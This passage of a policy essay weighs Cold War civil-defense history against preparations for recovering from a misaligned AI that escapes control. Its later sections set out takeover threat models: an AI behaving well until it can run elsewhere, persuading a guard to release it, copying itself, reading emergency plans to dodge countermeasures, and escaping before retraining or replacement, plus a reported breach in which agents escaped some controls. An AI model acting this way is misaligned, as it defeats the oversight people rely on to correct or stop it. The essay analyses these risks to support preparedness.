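A more lasting change also came early in Reagan's presidency, when the law first explicitly allowed local officials to use civil defense money to prepare for peacetime disasters. FEMA then responded to criticism of Reagan's program by planning for floods, chemical spills and nuclear attack together. In 1994 Congress repealed the Federal Civil Defense Act and moved what remained of it into disaster law.

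### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union built more than the United States did, but far less than its plans required. Geist, who studied the early shelters using Soviet archives, writes in his 2012 blog post as Sovietologist, *My Article on Soviet Civil Defense in the Journal of Cold War*, that shelter construction took up most of the civil defense budget between 1953 and 1962. The country built a significant number of shelters at considerable expense, but they were too few and too weak to protect the population from an all-out American attack.

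Nikita Khrushchev closed the program at the end of 1959, then revived it under the military after the Berlin crisis of 1961. It expanded most under Leonid Brezhnev, from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s.

Most of what the West knew about the program's size came from intelligence estimates. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986) estimated that the program had about 150,000 full-time staff and, in 1984, shelter for 11.2 percent of the urban population. Construction was only slightly outpacing population growth, so the agency expected that share to reach 11.5 percent by 1994. Most of the shelters it identified were at workplaces, because Soviet plans gave priority to leaders and essential workers.

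Other estimates were much higher. *Shelters in Soviet war survival strategy*, a report from the University of Miami, put capacity at 50 to 60 percent in cities that might be targets. It relied on human sources and published Soviet material, and Soviet writers had reason to describe the program as it was supposed to be. The CIA's figure is probably closer to the truth, although its analysts could not inspect the shelters either.

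The Soviet Union planned to evacuate most city dwellers. The CIA thought it might move 92 million people out of 331 cities. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote in its 1979 report, *The Effects of Nuclear War*, that each resident reportedly had an assigned area on a collective farm, and that the farmers had lists of the people they would take in. If there was no fallout shelter, the evacuees would dig one. It is unclear how well they would have managed, because ordinary citizens paid little attention to civil defense lectures and, in the CIA's account, treated exercises largely as a chance to socialize.

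The cost of the Soviet program is hard to compare with American spending. The CIA could price only four parts of it, which came to about 470 million rubles in 1984. It estimated that the same effort would have cost $4.5 billion in the United States, but 77 percent of that was for personnel, whose pay would have been far higher in America. The remaining $1 billion or so was still about six times the entire US civil defense budget.

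### Britain and Switzerland

Britain did much less than either superpower to shelter its people, and it had no program of public shelters. The Home Office put the cost of purpose-built shelters for everyone at tens of billions of pounds. Britain disbanded its main volunteer force, the Civil Defence Corps, in 1968 and closed nearly half of the small underground posts from which other volunteers would have tracked explosions and fallout. About 870 stayed open until 1991.

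The government planned for people to stay at home. *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that officials had intended to distribute only if war seemed close, went on public sale in 1980 for 50 pence. It told each household to choose the room furthest from the outside walls and the roof, and to build an "inner refuge" there by leaning doors against a wall and covering them with bags of earth or sand. The family would spend much of the two weeks after an attack in this refuge.

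Margaret Thatcher's government planned to raise civil defense spending to about £45 million a year, or 80 pence per person. Many local councils opposed the policy, and so many refused to take part in a national exercise in 1982 that ministers had to cancel it.

In Switzerland, by contrast, voters approved a constitutional article on civil defense in 1959, and a law passed in the 1960s required the owners of new buildings to include a shelter or help pay for a public one. Families used these blast shelters to store wine and skis in peacetime. They had reinforced concrete, an armored door and filtered ventilation, but could not have survived a direct hit.

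The rule applied mainly to new construction, so coverage grew over decades. By 2006 Switzerland had about 8.6 million shelter places for 7.5 million people. The shelters were worth around 12 billion francs, or roughly 1,400 francs per place, and private owners had paid for much of that.

The number of shelter places is a poor measure of how well shelters would work. The largest Swiss shelter used a pair of road tunnels in Lucerne and was meant to hold 20,000 people. In a 1987 exercise, preparing it took far longer than planned, and one of its huge doors would not close properly.

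### Why the superpowers planned more than they built

Geist blames domestic politics for how little the superpowers built. He rejects the explanations that hydrogen bombs had made shelters pointless or that shelters cost too much. His best evidence is that both programs were already failing in the years before the mid-1950s, when bombs were still smaller and civil defense looked more plausible.

In the United States, a few well-placed members of Congress held civil defense funding to a small fraction of what officials wanted, well before civil defense became unpopular (Blanchard). One of them, Albert Thomas, could block the shelter program even after the House had voted for it, because his subcommittee had to approve its funding.

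Soviet officials didn't have to persuade a legislature, but ideology and secrecy hindered them. Top Party leaders had to approve any assumptions about what a nuclear war would be like, so planners could not keep up as weapons changed. Geist finds that Soviet ideology encouraged civil defense but also made it less believable.

In both the United States and the Soviet Union, officials cited the discovery of fallout to argue for larger civil defense programs, but this backfired. Eisenhower gave his civil defense agency more responsibilities and less money, while Khrushchev shut his down. CISAC's *Armageddon Insurance* (2014), the abstract of a talk by Geist at Stanford, adds that civil defense policy sometimes directly contradicted a country's declared nuclear strategy.

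Geist's explanation is persuasive, but he may discount cost too much. Eisenhower rejected the shelters proposed in the Gaither report partly because he wanted a balanced budget. Still, the United States could have afforded $25 billion over several years if it had wanted shelters as much as it wanted bombers, so the decision was at least partly about priorities.

The Swiss program also suggests that the way shelters were funded mattered. American officials had to ask for shelter money every year, and Congress was generous only soon after a crisis. In Switzerland, shelters were part of the cost of constructing a building, so the program did not depend on an annual vote. Switzerland was also small, rich, neutral and less likely to be a target, so the same approach might not have worked as well elsewhere.

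### What outlived the Cold War

The shelters were less useful after the Cold War than the organizations and warning systems around them. In 1951 the United States set up CONELRAD, which would send a warning of attack to a few radio stations for others to pass on. The Emergency Broadcast System replaced it in 1963, and the Emergency Alert System followed in 1997. No president ever used the Emergency Broadcast System to announce an attack, but local officials and broadcasters activated it more than 20,000 times between 1976 and 1996 for severe weather and other emergencies. Many towns also sounded their air-raid sirens for tornadoes.

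FEMA inherited the federal civil defense program, and many cities kept the emergency operations centers they had built for a nuclear war. Soviet leaders were already growing more skeptical of civil defense when the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 led them to also turn their program into a peacetime emergency service. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 replaced Cold War civil defense laws.

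Roberts (2014) argues in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* that historians have focused too much on whether civil defense could have protected Americans from attack. Civil defense agencies, drills and techniques also helped communities respond to floods, fires and hurricanes. According to the article's abstract, published as *The Forgotten Lessons of Civil Defense for the Homeland Security Era*, civil defenders trained volunteers, taught people about fire and flood safety, and involved the public more than today's homeland security programs do.

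As Hurricane Carla approached Texas in September 1961, local civil defense offices helped organize one of the largest evacuations the country had seen. Several hundred thousand people left the coast, and fewer than 50 died, although the storm was very powerful. But forecasters had also tracked Carla for days, so it is impossible to say how many of the evacuees owed their lives to civil defense.

There is better evidence that warnings in general save lives. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated in 2005 that expected deaths from a tornado fell by about 45 percent after the US weather service installed modern radar, which let forecasters issue earlier and more accurate warnings. The sirens and broadcast alerts that civil defense left behind helped those warnings reach people, but nobody has separated their effect from the radar's.

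## The argument that defenses are futile

Many critics of civil defense believed that no shelter or evacuation plan could make much difference in a nuclear war, so governments should put all their effort into preventing one. Some people now argue similarly that an AI system capable of escaping human control would also be able to defeat any plan to stop it. If they are right, kill switches, chip licenses and manual backups are not worth their cost.

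The nuclear argument runs as follows:

1. A nuclear attack would overwhelm any defense.
2. An attacker can add weapons more cheaply than a defender can add protection.
3. The survivors could not rebuild their society.
4. Preparing to survive an attack is therefore a waste of effort.

### The physicians' case

Doctors were among the most effective advocates of this view. Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group that campaigned against nuclear weapons, pointed out that doctors could do almost nothing to help after a nuclear war. Doctors concentrate on preventing diseases they can't treat, and the group wanted governments to concentrate on preventing nuclear war for the same reason.

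*The Counterfeit Ark* (Leaning and Keyes, 1984) collected the group's objections to crisis relocation, the US evacuation plan. In the foreword, Jerome Wiesner, once President Kennedy's science adviser, called the policy wrong morally, strategically and operationally. Noel Gayler, a retired admiral, argued that the Soviet Union would aim at the places evacuees had gone. Irwin Redlener warned that gangs of children might form and add to a general social collapse. Sincere (1984), in *Book ignores Soviet peril in attack on civil defense*, dismissed both arguments as absurd, but conceded that the book had found some faulty assumptions in the government's evacuation plans.

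Herbert Abrams, a Stanford radiologist who campaigned against nuclear weapons, noted that about 80 percent of US hospitals were in urban areas that an attack would probably destroy. He estimated that in one government war scenario there would be one hospital bed for every 563 severely injured people.

Abrams's estimate is a good reason to expect that most of the wounded would get no treatment. But preventing injuries matters more when there is no hospital to treat them, so the estimate doesn't justify giving up on shelters.

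Some opponents of nuclear weapons went further. Reason's *Don't Plan to Die* (1982) attributes a "no survivors" thesis to Helen Caldicott, a central figure in the physicians' group, and to Jonathan Schell's bestseller *The Fate of the Earth*, and criticizes such claims for hampering efforts to prepare. The futility argument could still succeed if many people survived an attack, provided that preparation had little effect on how many survived or on what happened to them afterward.

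### Kahn's table of postwar states

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued that nuclear wars would not all be equally hopeless. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) includes a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states" for the United States.

| Americans dead | Time to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 year |
| 5 million | 2 years |
| 10 million | 5 years |
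| 20 million | 10 years |
| 40 million | 20 years |
| 80 million | 50 years |
| 160 million | 100 years |

According to Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, Kahn thought that the public in the early 1950s had trouble distinguishing a war that killed 2 million people from one that killed 100 million. The distinction matters because shelters that cut the toll from 80 million to 40 million would save 40 million people, even though the country would still have suffered the worst disaster in its history.

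The recovery column is much weaker. The deaths mostly double from one row to the next and the recovery times are round numbers, so the figures look more like an illustration than a calculation. Kahn warned that the results of an attack were "not really mathematically predictable".

### Official estimates with and without protection

By the late 1970s, several US agencies had calculated how many Americans would die in a large Soviet attack on military and economic targets. OTA compared their results in its 1979 report. The figures below are in millions and cover only the first 30 days.

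| Agency | No civil defense | People use existing shelters near home | Cities evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department (1977) | 155–165 | 110–145 | 40–55 |
| Defense Civil Preparedness Agency (1978) | 122 | 100 | 20 |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | 105–131 | 76–85 | About 65–90 |

OTA gives the arms control agency's evacuation estimate as 32 to 43 percent of the population, or roughly 65 to 90 million people.

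These estimates partly support the claim that an attack would overwhelm any defense, since tens of millions of people would die even after a successful evacuation. *Cold War estimates of deaths in nuclear conflict* (Burr, 2023) reports a similar conclusion from 1962, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara estimated that 100 surviving missiles could kill about 50 million people even with fallout protection. But every agency also found that protection could save tens of millions of lives, so a defense that fails to prevent a catastrophe can still make it much smaller.

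Protection could make a larger proportional difference in a more limited attack. If Soviet missiles hit only US missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases, fallout would cause most of the deaths. In the studies OTA summarizes, up to 11 percent of Americans would die if their buildings cut the radiation only to a third of its outdoor level. If everyone had shelter that cut it to one twenty-fifth, deaths could fall below 1 percent.

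In the official estimates, civil defense reduces casualties by up to about a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, if the enemy attacks only nuclear forces. In a large attack that also hits the economy, the best result in the table is a reduction from 122 million deaths to 20 million, a factor of about six. Kahn's admirers sometimes overstate the benefit. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of his book, he showed that civil defense reduces casualties "by orders of magnitude".

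### How the assumptions shaped the results

The agencies' estimates differed most when they assumed an evacuation, ranging from 20 million to 90 million deaths. The Defense Department assumed that 80 percent of people in high-risk areas would leave, and that everyone would find or improvise good protection from fallout. The arms control agency assumed that only cities of more than 25,000 people would evacuate, that evacuees could not improve their shelters, and that between a third and two-thirds of people outside the cities would have adequate shelter. It also assumed a heavier attack. The lowest estimate came from the agency that ran civil defense, which had an interest in showing that its plans would work.

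An earlier dispute shows how favorable assumptions could make a war look tolerable. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told senators that a Soviet attack on all 1,054 US missile silos would kill an estimated 800,000 civilians. Drell explains in *Limited Nuclear War* that this estimate assumed extensive civil defense and a public that used it. An Office of Technology Assessment panel that included Drell found some of the assumptions unreasonable, and the Pentagon revised its estimates, according to *Physics Today*. By 1979, the official estimate for an attack on the silos alone was roughly 2 to 20 million deaths, or 1 to 10 percent of the population.

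Officials sometimes mistook an assumption for a result. A 1976 simulation of crisis relocation assumed that 80 percent of people in target areas would evacuate and survive. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke describes how members of Congress and other officials later quoted the 80 percent figure as a finding.

#### Warning time

The number of lives an evacuation could save depended on the amount of warning. The CIA estimated in 1978 that in the worst case, a US attack would kill or injure well over 100 million people in the Soviet Union. A few days of evacuation and sheltering could cut casualties by more than half, and a week of preparation could reduce them to the low tens of millions. OTA warned that if the attack came while people were still on the road, more might die than if they had stayed at home.

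Estimates that assume enough warning therefore overstate the value of an evacuation plan. Suppose that 100 million people would die in their local shelters and 20 million after a full evacuation, as the civil defense agency estimated, but that only one attack in four came with enough warning to evacuate. The average death toll would be 80 million:

0.25 × 20 million + 0.75 × 100 million = 80 million

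Saving 20 million lives on average would not be futile, but it is only a quarter of the 80 million that the agency's estimate seems to imply.

#### Whether people would follow the plan

No one had good evidence of what the public would do. Some of the estimates assumed that 90 percent of people would use the available shelters, and others assumed only 66 percent. OTA said that counting on everyone to act rationally was like expecting a year without traffic deaths.

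After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. The advice applied to a few thousand people, but about 140,000 left. People may therefore be willing to evacuate, but not in the numbers or order that planners expect, and they could fill the roads that others need.

Digging shelters mattered as much as evacuating. A Boeing study estimated that a US attack would kill about 27 percent of the Soviet population if city dwellers walked away from their cities for a day without digging, and about 4 percent if they also dug simple shelters. T. K. Jones, who wrote the study, later became a Pentagon official notorious for claiming that everyone would survive if there were enough shovels. His estimate depends on unfrozen ground, an attacker who doesn't target the evacuees, and millions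 of tired people digging quickly and well.

### Whether attackers can add weapons more cheaply

If a country builds blast shelters in its cities, its enemy may aim more weapons at those cities. The arms control agency estimated that Soviet blast shelters might cut deaths by 20 percent, but that the United States could cancel this gain by aiming additional weapons at the cities. It could use weapons it already had, such as those on bombers and submarines put on alert during a crisis, and so offset an expensive shelter program at almost no cost.

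But an attacker that aims a weapon at a shelter can't use that weapon elsewhere. To break a strong shelter, it also has to explode the bomb closer to the ground, which shrinks the area where the blast destroys ordinary buildings.

Fallout protection is harder to offset because it is cheap. In one of OTA's examples, a family shelters for a week in a basement that reduces radiation to a tenth. If the total dose outside is 4,000 units, the family receives 400, which would kill about half of the people exposed to it if they had no medical care. If the family first piles 18 inches of earth against the windows and exposed walls, they receive about 40 units, which is relatively safe. An attacker would have to create ten times as much fallout to bring their dose back to 400.

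Many attackers would have no reason to try to overcome civilian defenses. Fallout from an attack on missile silos is a side effect, and killing civilians downwind gives the attacker no military advantage. The premise about cheap weapons is therefore much stronger if the enemy wants to kill as many civilians as possible.

Gayler assumed an enemy of this kind when he claimed that the Soviet Union would attack evacuees. Sincere replied that doing so would contradict Soviet military doctrine. The arms control agency's calculations for a US attack on Soviet evacuees show how much the enemy's intentions matter. Evacuation might hold Soviet deaths to between 25 and 35 million, but 50 million could die if the United States aimed at the evacuees. If it also used its reserve weapons and exploded its bombs on the ground to create more fallout, between 70 and 85 million might die.

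### Whether survivors could rebuild

People who survived the bombs and fallout could still die later from hunger, cold or disease. OTA describes a race in which survivors have to restore production before they use up their prewar supplies. Suppose they have a year's supply of food and can produce 40 percent of what they eat. The stored food covers the other 60 percent, so it lasts 20 months. If they can't feed themselves by then, many will starve.

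Kahn was optimistic about this race. As Wohlstetter notes, Kahn pointed out that the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt in six years. But the destruction was spread over several years, factories far from the front kept working, and allies sent supplies. A nuclear war could destroy most of a country's industry in a day. Undamaged factories might also have to close for lack of an essential part.

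OTA was less confident than Kahn but didn't rule out recovery. It thought that even a few million people could sustain a fairly modern economy under favorable circumstances, if they managed to organize themselves. A Cato Institute paper, by contrast, argued that experts had greatly understated the damage a nuclear war would do to society, and doubted that crisis relocation would work.

Research on nuclear winter later strengthened the pessimists' case. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, an effect that the 1970s estimates left out. A 2022 study in the journal *Nature Food* found that more than five billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. That result depends on how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, which scientists dispute. If it is even roughly right, food stocks might save more lives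 than shelters, and the survivors of a large war could expect little help from abroad.

The claim that survivors couldn't rebuild is therefore plausible for the largest wars, but nobody has shown that it holds for all nuclear wars. The conclusion that all preparation is wasted also generalizes from the largest wars. Even if preparation were useless against thousands of warheads, it could still be worth having against ten, and no government can know in advance which attack it will face.

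### The AI version

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known case that people could not recover from a serious enough AI failure. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, AI much better than any human at almost every mental task. They argue that current methods can't reliably give such an AI the aims its developers want, and that people would lose any conflict with it.

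People who make this argument don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win. A beginner playing chess against the best program can be sure of losing but can't predict its moves, because that would require playing as well as the program does. Similarly, explaining why one takeover plan would fail is little comfort, since a superintelligence could see the same problem and choose another. It might also use technology that people don't yet understand.

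An AI that can foresee how people would respond also has no reason to reveal itself too early. If it expects the authorities to cut its power, it can behave well until it can run on other computers. By the time anyone notices a problem, it may have prepared for every countermeasure they are likely to try.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people would get only one chance with a superintelligence. Engineers usually make dangerous technologies safer by studying failures, but a failure here would leave nobody to study it. Tests on weaker AI are an imperfect substitute because those systems don't yet have the abilities that make a superintelligence so dangerous.

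Yudkowsky has tried to show that even a well-contained AI could persuade someone to release it. In a handful of games in the 2000s, he played an AI in a text conversation with a volunteer who could release it. He persuaded several volunteers to let him out, but others refused. The results are suggestive at most, because there were so few games and the volunteers had much less at stake than a real guard would.

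The two authors conclude that governments should stop anyone from building superintelligence. They want an international ban that would put large collections of AI chips under monitoring. Some recovery measures, such as a register of chips that could help a government find a rogue AI, could also help enforce a ban. So their argument mainly counts against measures that are useful only after a superintelligence has escaped.

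#### How it differs from the nuclear argument

The AI version of the argument is stronger in one important respect. A pile of earth works against fallout because fallout doesn't adapt, but a misaligned AI might search for a way around every defense. It could read published emergency plans, and making another copy of itself could take far less effort than responders would need to find that copy. The AI would then be like an attacker who can cheaply add more weapons.

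But an AI can foresee a countermeasure without being able to defeat it. An AI that knows a power station has a manual cut-off still has to reach the switch or persuade someone not to use it. The chess comparison is misleading because both players in chess start with the same pieces. Even the best program will lose to a competent player if it starts with few enough pieces, and an AI with only a few stolen servers would be at a similar disadvantage against a prepared society.

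Chess also shows why people shouldn't rely too heavily on such an advantage. Versions of the program Leela built for handicap games have often beaten experienced players in fast games despite starting without a queen. Nobody knows how large a material advantage people would need against a superintelligence, or how quickly it could make up the difference.

### Dangerous systems that people can still stop

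People often extend the claim that recovery is futile from superintelligence to any AI that can escape its developer's control, though the two are very different. Many systems could fall between a coding agent that deletes a database and an AI that nobody can stop. Such systems could do terrible harm but still depend on hardware people can find.

The Hugging Face breach falls at the less severe end of this range. The agents escaped some controls but hadn't prepared for every countermeasure, because OpenAI could still shut down the model on its own machines. The agent on leased hardware in Colgan and colleagues' example would be more dangerous, but people could still stop it if they could get the data center's operator to act.

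There are reasons to expect more failures of this kind. AI abilities are uneven, so a system could be excellent at breaking into computers and poor at keeping itself running afterward. A misaligned system might also have a good reason to act before it is ready, because if it waits, its developer may retrain it or replace it with a model that has different aims. An AI that expects to be replaced next month might prefer a 20 percent chance of escaping now to no chance later. Some systems may not plan patiently, because their training has encouraged them to do whatever gets them through the current task.

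The argument that defenses are futile is much more convincing once an AI has spread worldwide. Vermeer found no good way for the United States, acting alone and at short notice, to stop such an AI. His findings apply less to an agent in three known data centers.

#### What success against weak systems proves

Yudkowsky and Soares give a good reason not to take comfort from incidents like the Hugging Face breach. People were able to stop those systems because the systems were weak, so those incidents are little evidence of whether people could stop a strong one.

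The record of caught agents is also biased, because it leaves out any agent that hid successfully. If a company has caught and shut down 50 misbehaving agents, that total doesn't show how many others it missed. A more capable successor could also read about the 50 failures and learn what to avoid, so its chance of being caught might be far lower than the record suggests.

This is a strong objection to using past successes as evidence that people could contain a superintelligence, but a weaker one to preparing for less capable systems. A plan that stops a less capable system is useful even if it would fail against a smarter one. The plan would still be a poor investment if the systems it could stop existed only briefly. If AI went from easy to stop to impossible to stop within a few months, a government that took five years to install better cut-offs would finish too late.

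### What partial protection is worth

The benefit of better preparation depends on the mix of failures. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 percent of failures are minor, 30 percent intermediate and 10 percent extreme. Suppose also that people recover from every minor failure and from no extreme one, and that better preparation raises the recovery rate for intermediate failures from 40 percent to 70 percent.

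| Type of failure | Share of all failures | Unrecovered before | Unrecovered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Intermediate | 30% | 18% | 9% |
| Extreme | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 28% | 19% |

The preparation doesn't help with extreme failures, but it cuts the total share of unrecovered failures by about a third. To get the same result from prevention alone, people would have to prevent about a third of all failures.

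The same preparation helps less if intermediate failures are rare. If only 5 percent of failures were intermediate and 35 percent were extreme, it would reduce unrecovered failures from 38 percent to 36.5 percent. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might find this mix more realistic for the most advanced systems.

Counting failures also treats them all as equally bad. If an extreme failure does 100 times as much harm as an unrecovered intermediate one, 100 failures in the original mix would do 1,018 units of harm before the improvement and 1,009 after it, a reduction of less than 1 percent. Preventing 1 percent of each of the three types of failure would reduce harm slightly more. This is a better argument for putting prevention first than the claim that recovery is impossible.

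But this argument assumes that intermediate failures never become extreme. An AI that people fail to stop may keep acquiring money and computers and making copies of itself. If one in ten of the intermediate failures that people didn't recover from eventually became extreme, the same preparation would reduce total harm by about 8 percent, because it would stop some of those systems while they still depended on a few machines that people could find.

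## The argument that defenses are destabilizing

Some critics of civil defense worried more that it might work, or that an enemy might think it would, than that it would fail. A country that could protect its people might become more willing to fight, and a rival that feared this might attack first. Plans for stopping a misaligned AI raise a similar concern, because both foreign governments and the AI can react to them.

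### Deterrence by mutual vulnerability

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other even after suffering a surprise attack, because some of their weapons would survive, especially the missiles on submarines. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. In 1968 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, estimated that the Soviet Union would not attack if the United States could still kill a fifth to a quarter of its population and destroy half its industry in response.

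When both countries have a secure second strike and unprotected populations, neither gains by striking first, even in a crisis. This is called crisis stability, and protecting one population could upset it. If shelters halved a country's expected losses, its leaders might risk war over something they would otherwise have given up. Its rival might then build more weapons to restore the threat or, in a crisis, attack before everyone reached shelter.

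Whether defenses encourage a first strike depends on the kind of protection. Suppose a government expects to lose 80 million people if it strikes first and 100 million if its enemy does. If it cares only about its own dead, it should strike first once it thinks an enemy attack is more than 80 percent likely. Shelters that halve both losses leave that threshold unchanged, because 40 million is still 80 percent of 50 million.

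Evacuation is more dangerous, because the side that chooses when the war starts can empty its cities beforehand. If evacuation cut the losses from striking first to 20 million, while a surprise attack would still kill 100 million, the threshold would fall to 20 percent.

### Why defenses can't easily be both futile and destabilizing

If civil defense saves hardly anyone, it doesn't make war less damaging to the country that builds it, so a rival has no reason to fear it. A critic who calls the same program both futile and destabilizing therefore has to explain why the rival would react to something useless.

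The best explanation is that the rival might overrate the program. Military planners usually prepare for the worst case, and official manuals make a shelter program look better than it is. Some Americans probably overrated the Soviet program. The University of Miami report, for example, put Soviet shelter capacity far higher than the CIA later did.

A defense could also be useless in an all-out war but effective in a smaller one, and so might tempt leaders to start a limited war that then grew. This argument avoids the contradiction by giving up the claim that all civil defense is futile.

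### Nitze's warning and the CIA's answer

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate limits on missile defenses, made the best-known American case that Soviet civil defense was destabilizing. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976, he cited a Soviet manual's estimate that evacuation and shelter would hold casualties to 3 or 4 percent of the population, even if the United States attacked Soviet cities. That would have been about 8 to 10 million people. McNamara's standard required being able to kill at least 50 million, so if the manual was right, the United States had lost much of its ability to deter.

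The CIA's 1978 assessment was far less optimistic about Soviet chances. It estimated that even with a week of preparation, Soviet casualties would be in the low tens of millions. It also found that Soviet measures could not prevent massive damage to industry. The agency concluded that Soviet leaders could not be confident in their civil defenses and that the program would not embolden them to run a higher risk of nuclear war.

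Nitze still had a point, because casualties in the low tens of millions would also fall short of McNamara's standard for deaths. But factories can't be evacuated, so the United States could still have met McNamara's standard for industrial destruction. It could also have targeted the evacuees, which might have raised deaths to his standard. Soviet civil defense could seriously weaken deterrence only if American leaders ruled out targeting evacuees and Soviet leaders didn't mind losing most of their industry.

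The American reaction was also mild. In 1978 President Carter directed that US civil defense should contribute to deterrence and reduce the chance that the Soviet Union could coerce the United States in a crisis, but Congress continued to spend very little on it. Soviet missile defenses around Moscow had a much larger effect. They were one reason the United States began putting several warheads on each missile.

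### An evacuation that looks like preparation for war

Evacuating a large country would take days, and a rival would see it happening. A government might order an evacuation because it feared an attack or because it was planning one, and the rival would have little time to work out which.

The second possibility was plausible. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy asked whether the government could evacuate American cities within range of Cuba before US forces invaded the island. Steuart Pittman, his civil defense chief, pointed out that the existing fallout protection was in the cities. Kennedy did not order an evacuation, but if he had, Soviet observers would have been right to read it as a sign that an invasion was coming.

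In the early 1980s, the KGB ran an operation called RYAN to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. In 1983, it told its London office to watch blood donation centers, civil defense shelters and the places where officials and their families might go, among other things. Ordinary preparations for a disaster could therefore have added to Soviet fears.

American planners hoped to answer a Soviet evacuation with one of their own. This would have reduced the Soviet advantage, but each country would have had a reason to attack before the other finished evacuating. Neither superpower ever ordered a mass evacuation during a crisis, so nobody knows how the other would have responded. Still, the danger is plausible enough to favor basement shelters, which people can use at the last minute, over plans that require several days' notice.

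### The 1972 treaty and the Swiss exception

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 applied the logic of mutual vulnerability to missile defenses. It allowed each superpower two small sites for interceptor missiles, which a later agreement reduced to one. In 1967, when McNamara urged Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin to limit missile defenses, Kosygin had objected that defending one's country was moral and that offensive weapons were the problem.

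The treaty placed no limits on shelters or evacuation plans, although the Soviet Union was expanding its civil defense at the time. This suggests that the negotiators found shelters much less threatening than interceptors, which might have stopped a weakened retaliatory strike altogether. But it isn't conclusive, because shelters would also have been harder to regulate. No one could have counted every reinforced basement the way satellites could spot the large radars that missile defenses needed.

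Switzerland's shelters protected a larger share of its people than either superpower's did, and they alarmed nobody. Switzerland was neutral and had no nuclear weapons, so its shelters could not have helped it launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation. Protection is threatening only when a country also has the means and a possible motive to attack. The Swiss case is therefore a good reason to reject the claim that shelters are destabilizing in themselves, though we can't infer much from it about how the superpowers would have reacted to each other's shelters.

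### Hardening AI facilities against a rival state

The closest AI equivalent of mutual vulnerability is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that if one country raced toward superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than risk domination or an AI that escaped control. The sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to destroying a data center.

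MAIM works only if rivals can sabotage one another's AI projects. Burying data centers would be very expensive, but a country that did it anyway could race ahead with less fear of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with missile defense. They cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and want countries to reach an understanding not to fortify their facilities.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that threats of sabotage would make war more likely. He argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify an attack, and that there is no obvious point to launch one, so each side would watch the other anxiously, unsure when to strike.

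Mazarr also thinks MAIM misreads the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could disarm the other in a first strike, not because each constantly threatened to try. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, disperse and harden their facilities, and prepare society to keep functioning during disruptions.

The disagreement is partly about what a data center corresponds to in the nuclear comparison. Mutual deterrence required cities to be exposed and weapons to be well protected. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI projects more like the cities, which have to stay exposed so that both sides are deterred, while Mazarr treats them more like the weapons, which are safest when nobody is tempted to attack them.

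Whether defenses are destabilizing depends on how decisive a lead in AI would be. If the leading country could use superintelligence to disarm its rival, protecting the project would look like the beginning of an attack. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, so that neither country suddenly gains such an advantage, but he admits that a sudden threshold would change his assessment.

A government's beliefs could matter as much as the facts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another series of RAND exercises, in which players who thought the first country to build advanced AI would gain an advantage favored a more aggressive response. A government that believed this might see a reinforced data center as a reason to hurry.

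#### The AGI Rideout strategy

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take an approach closer to Mazarr's in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

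The resilience half of the strategy seems safer than the other half. A spare data center can't be used to attack anyone, but a rival might see new ways of defeating its weapons as preparation for an attack. Mueller points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a country can't make its AI facilities as secure as possible to discourage an attack and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rivals. But he notes that many resilience measures pose little threat to other countries, and that getting better at identifying attackers is clearly desirable.

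Most preparations for recovering from a misaligned AI belong in that unthreatening group. Manual controls at a waterworks don't protect an AI project from sabotage, and a working shutdown system makes the project easier to stop. Resilience to cyberattacks may be an exception, because a society that could withstand them might be more willing to launch its own. But it would still have to fear other kinds of retaliation, including nuclear weapons.

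The independent power, hidden backup sites and thick walls that protect a data center from foreign attack would also help a rogue AI inside survive the government's own attempts to stop it. A government that hardens AI facilities should therefore also keep a means of shutdown inside each one, controlled by people whom the AI can't easily impersonate.

Other countries could also misread emergency measures as hostile, much as they could misread an evacuation. A nuclear electromagnetic pulse aimed at a rogue AI could look like a nuclear first strike, and even abruptly disconnecting a country's international cables might look like preparation for a cyberattack. An agreed warning message would help, particularly if the government sent it before disconnecting the cables, because the message would travel over them.

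### An AI that expects people to shut it down

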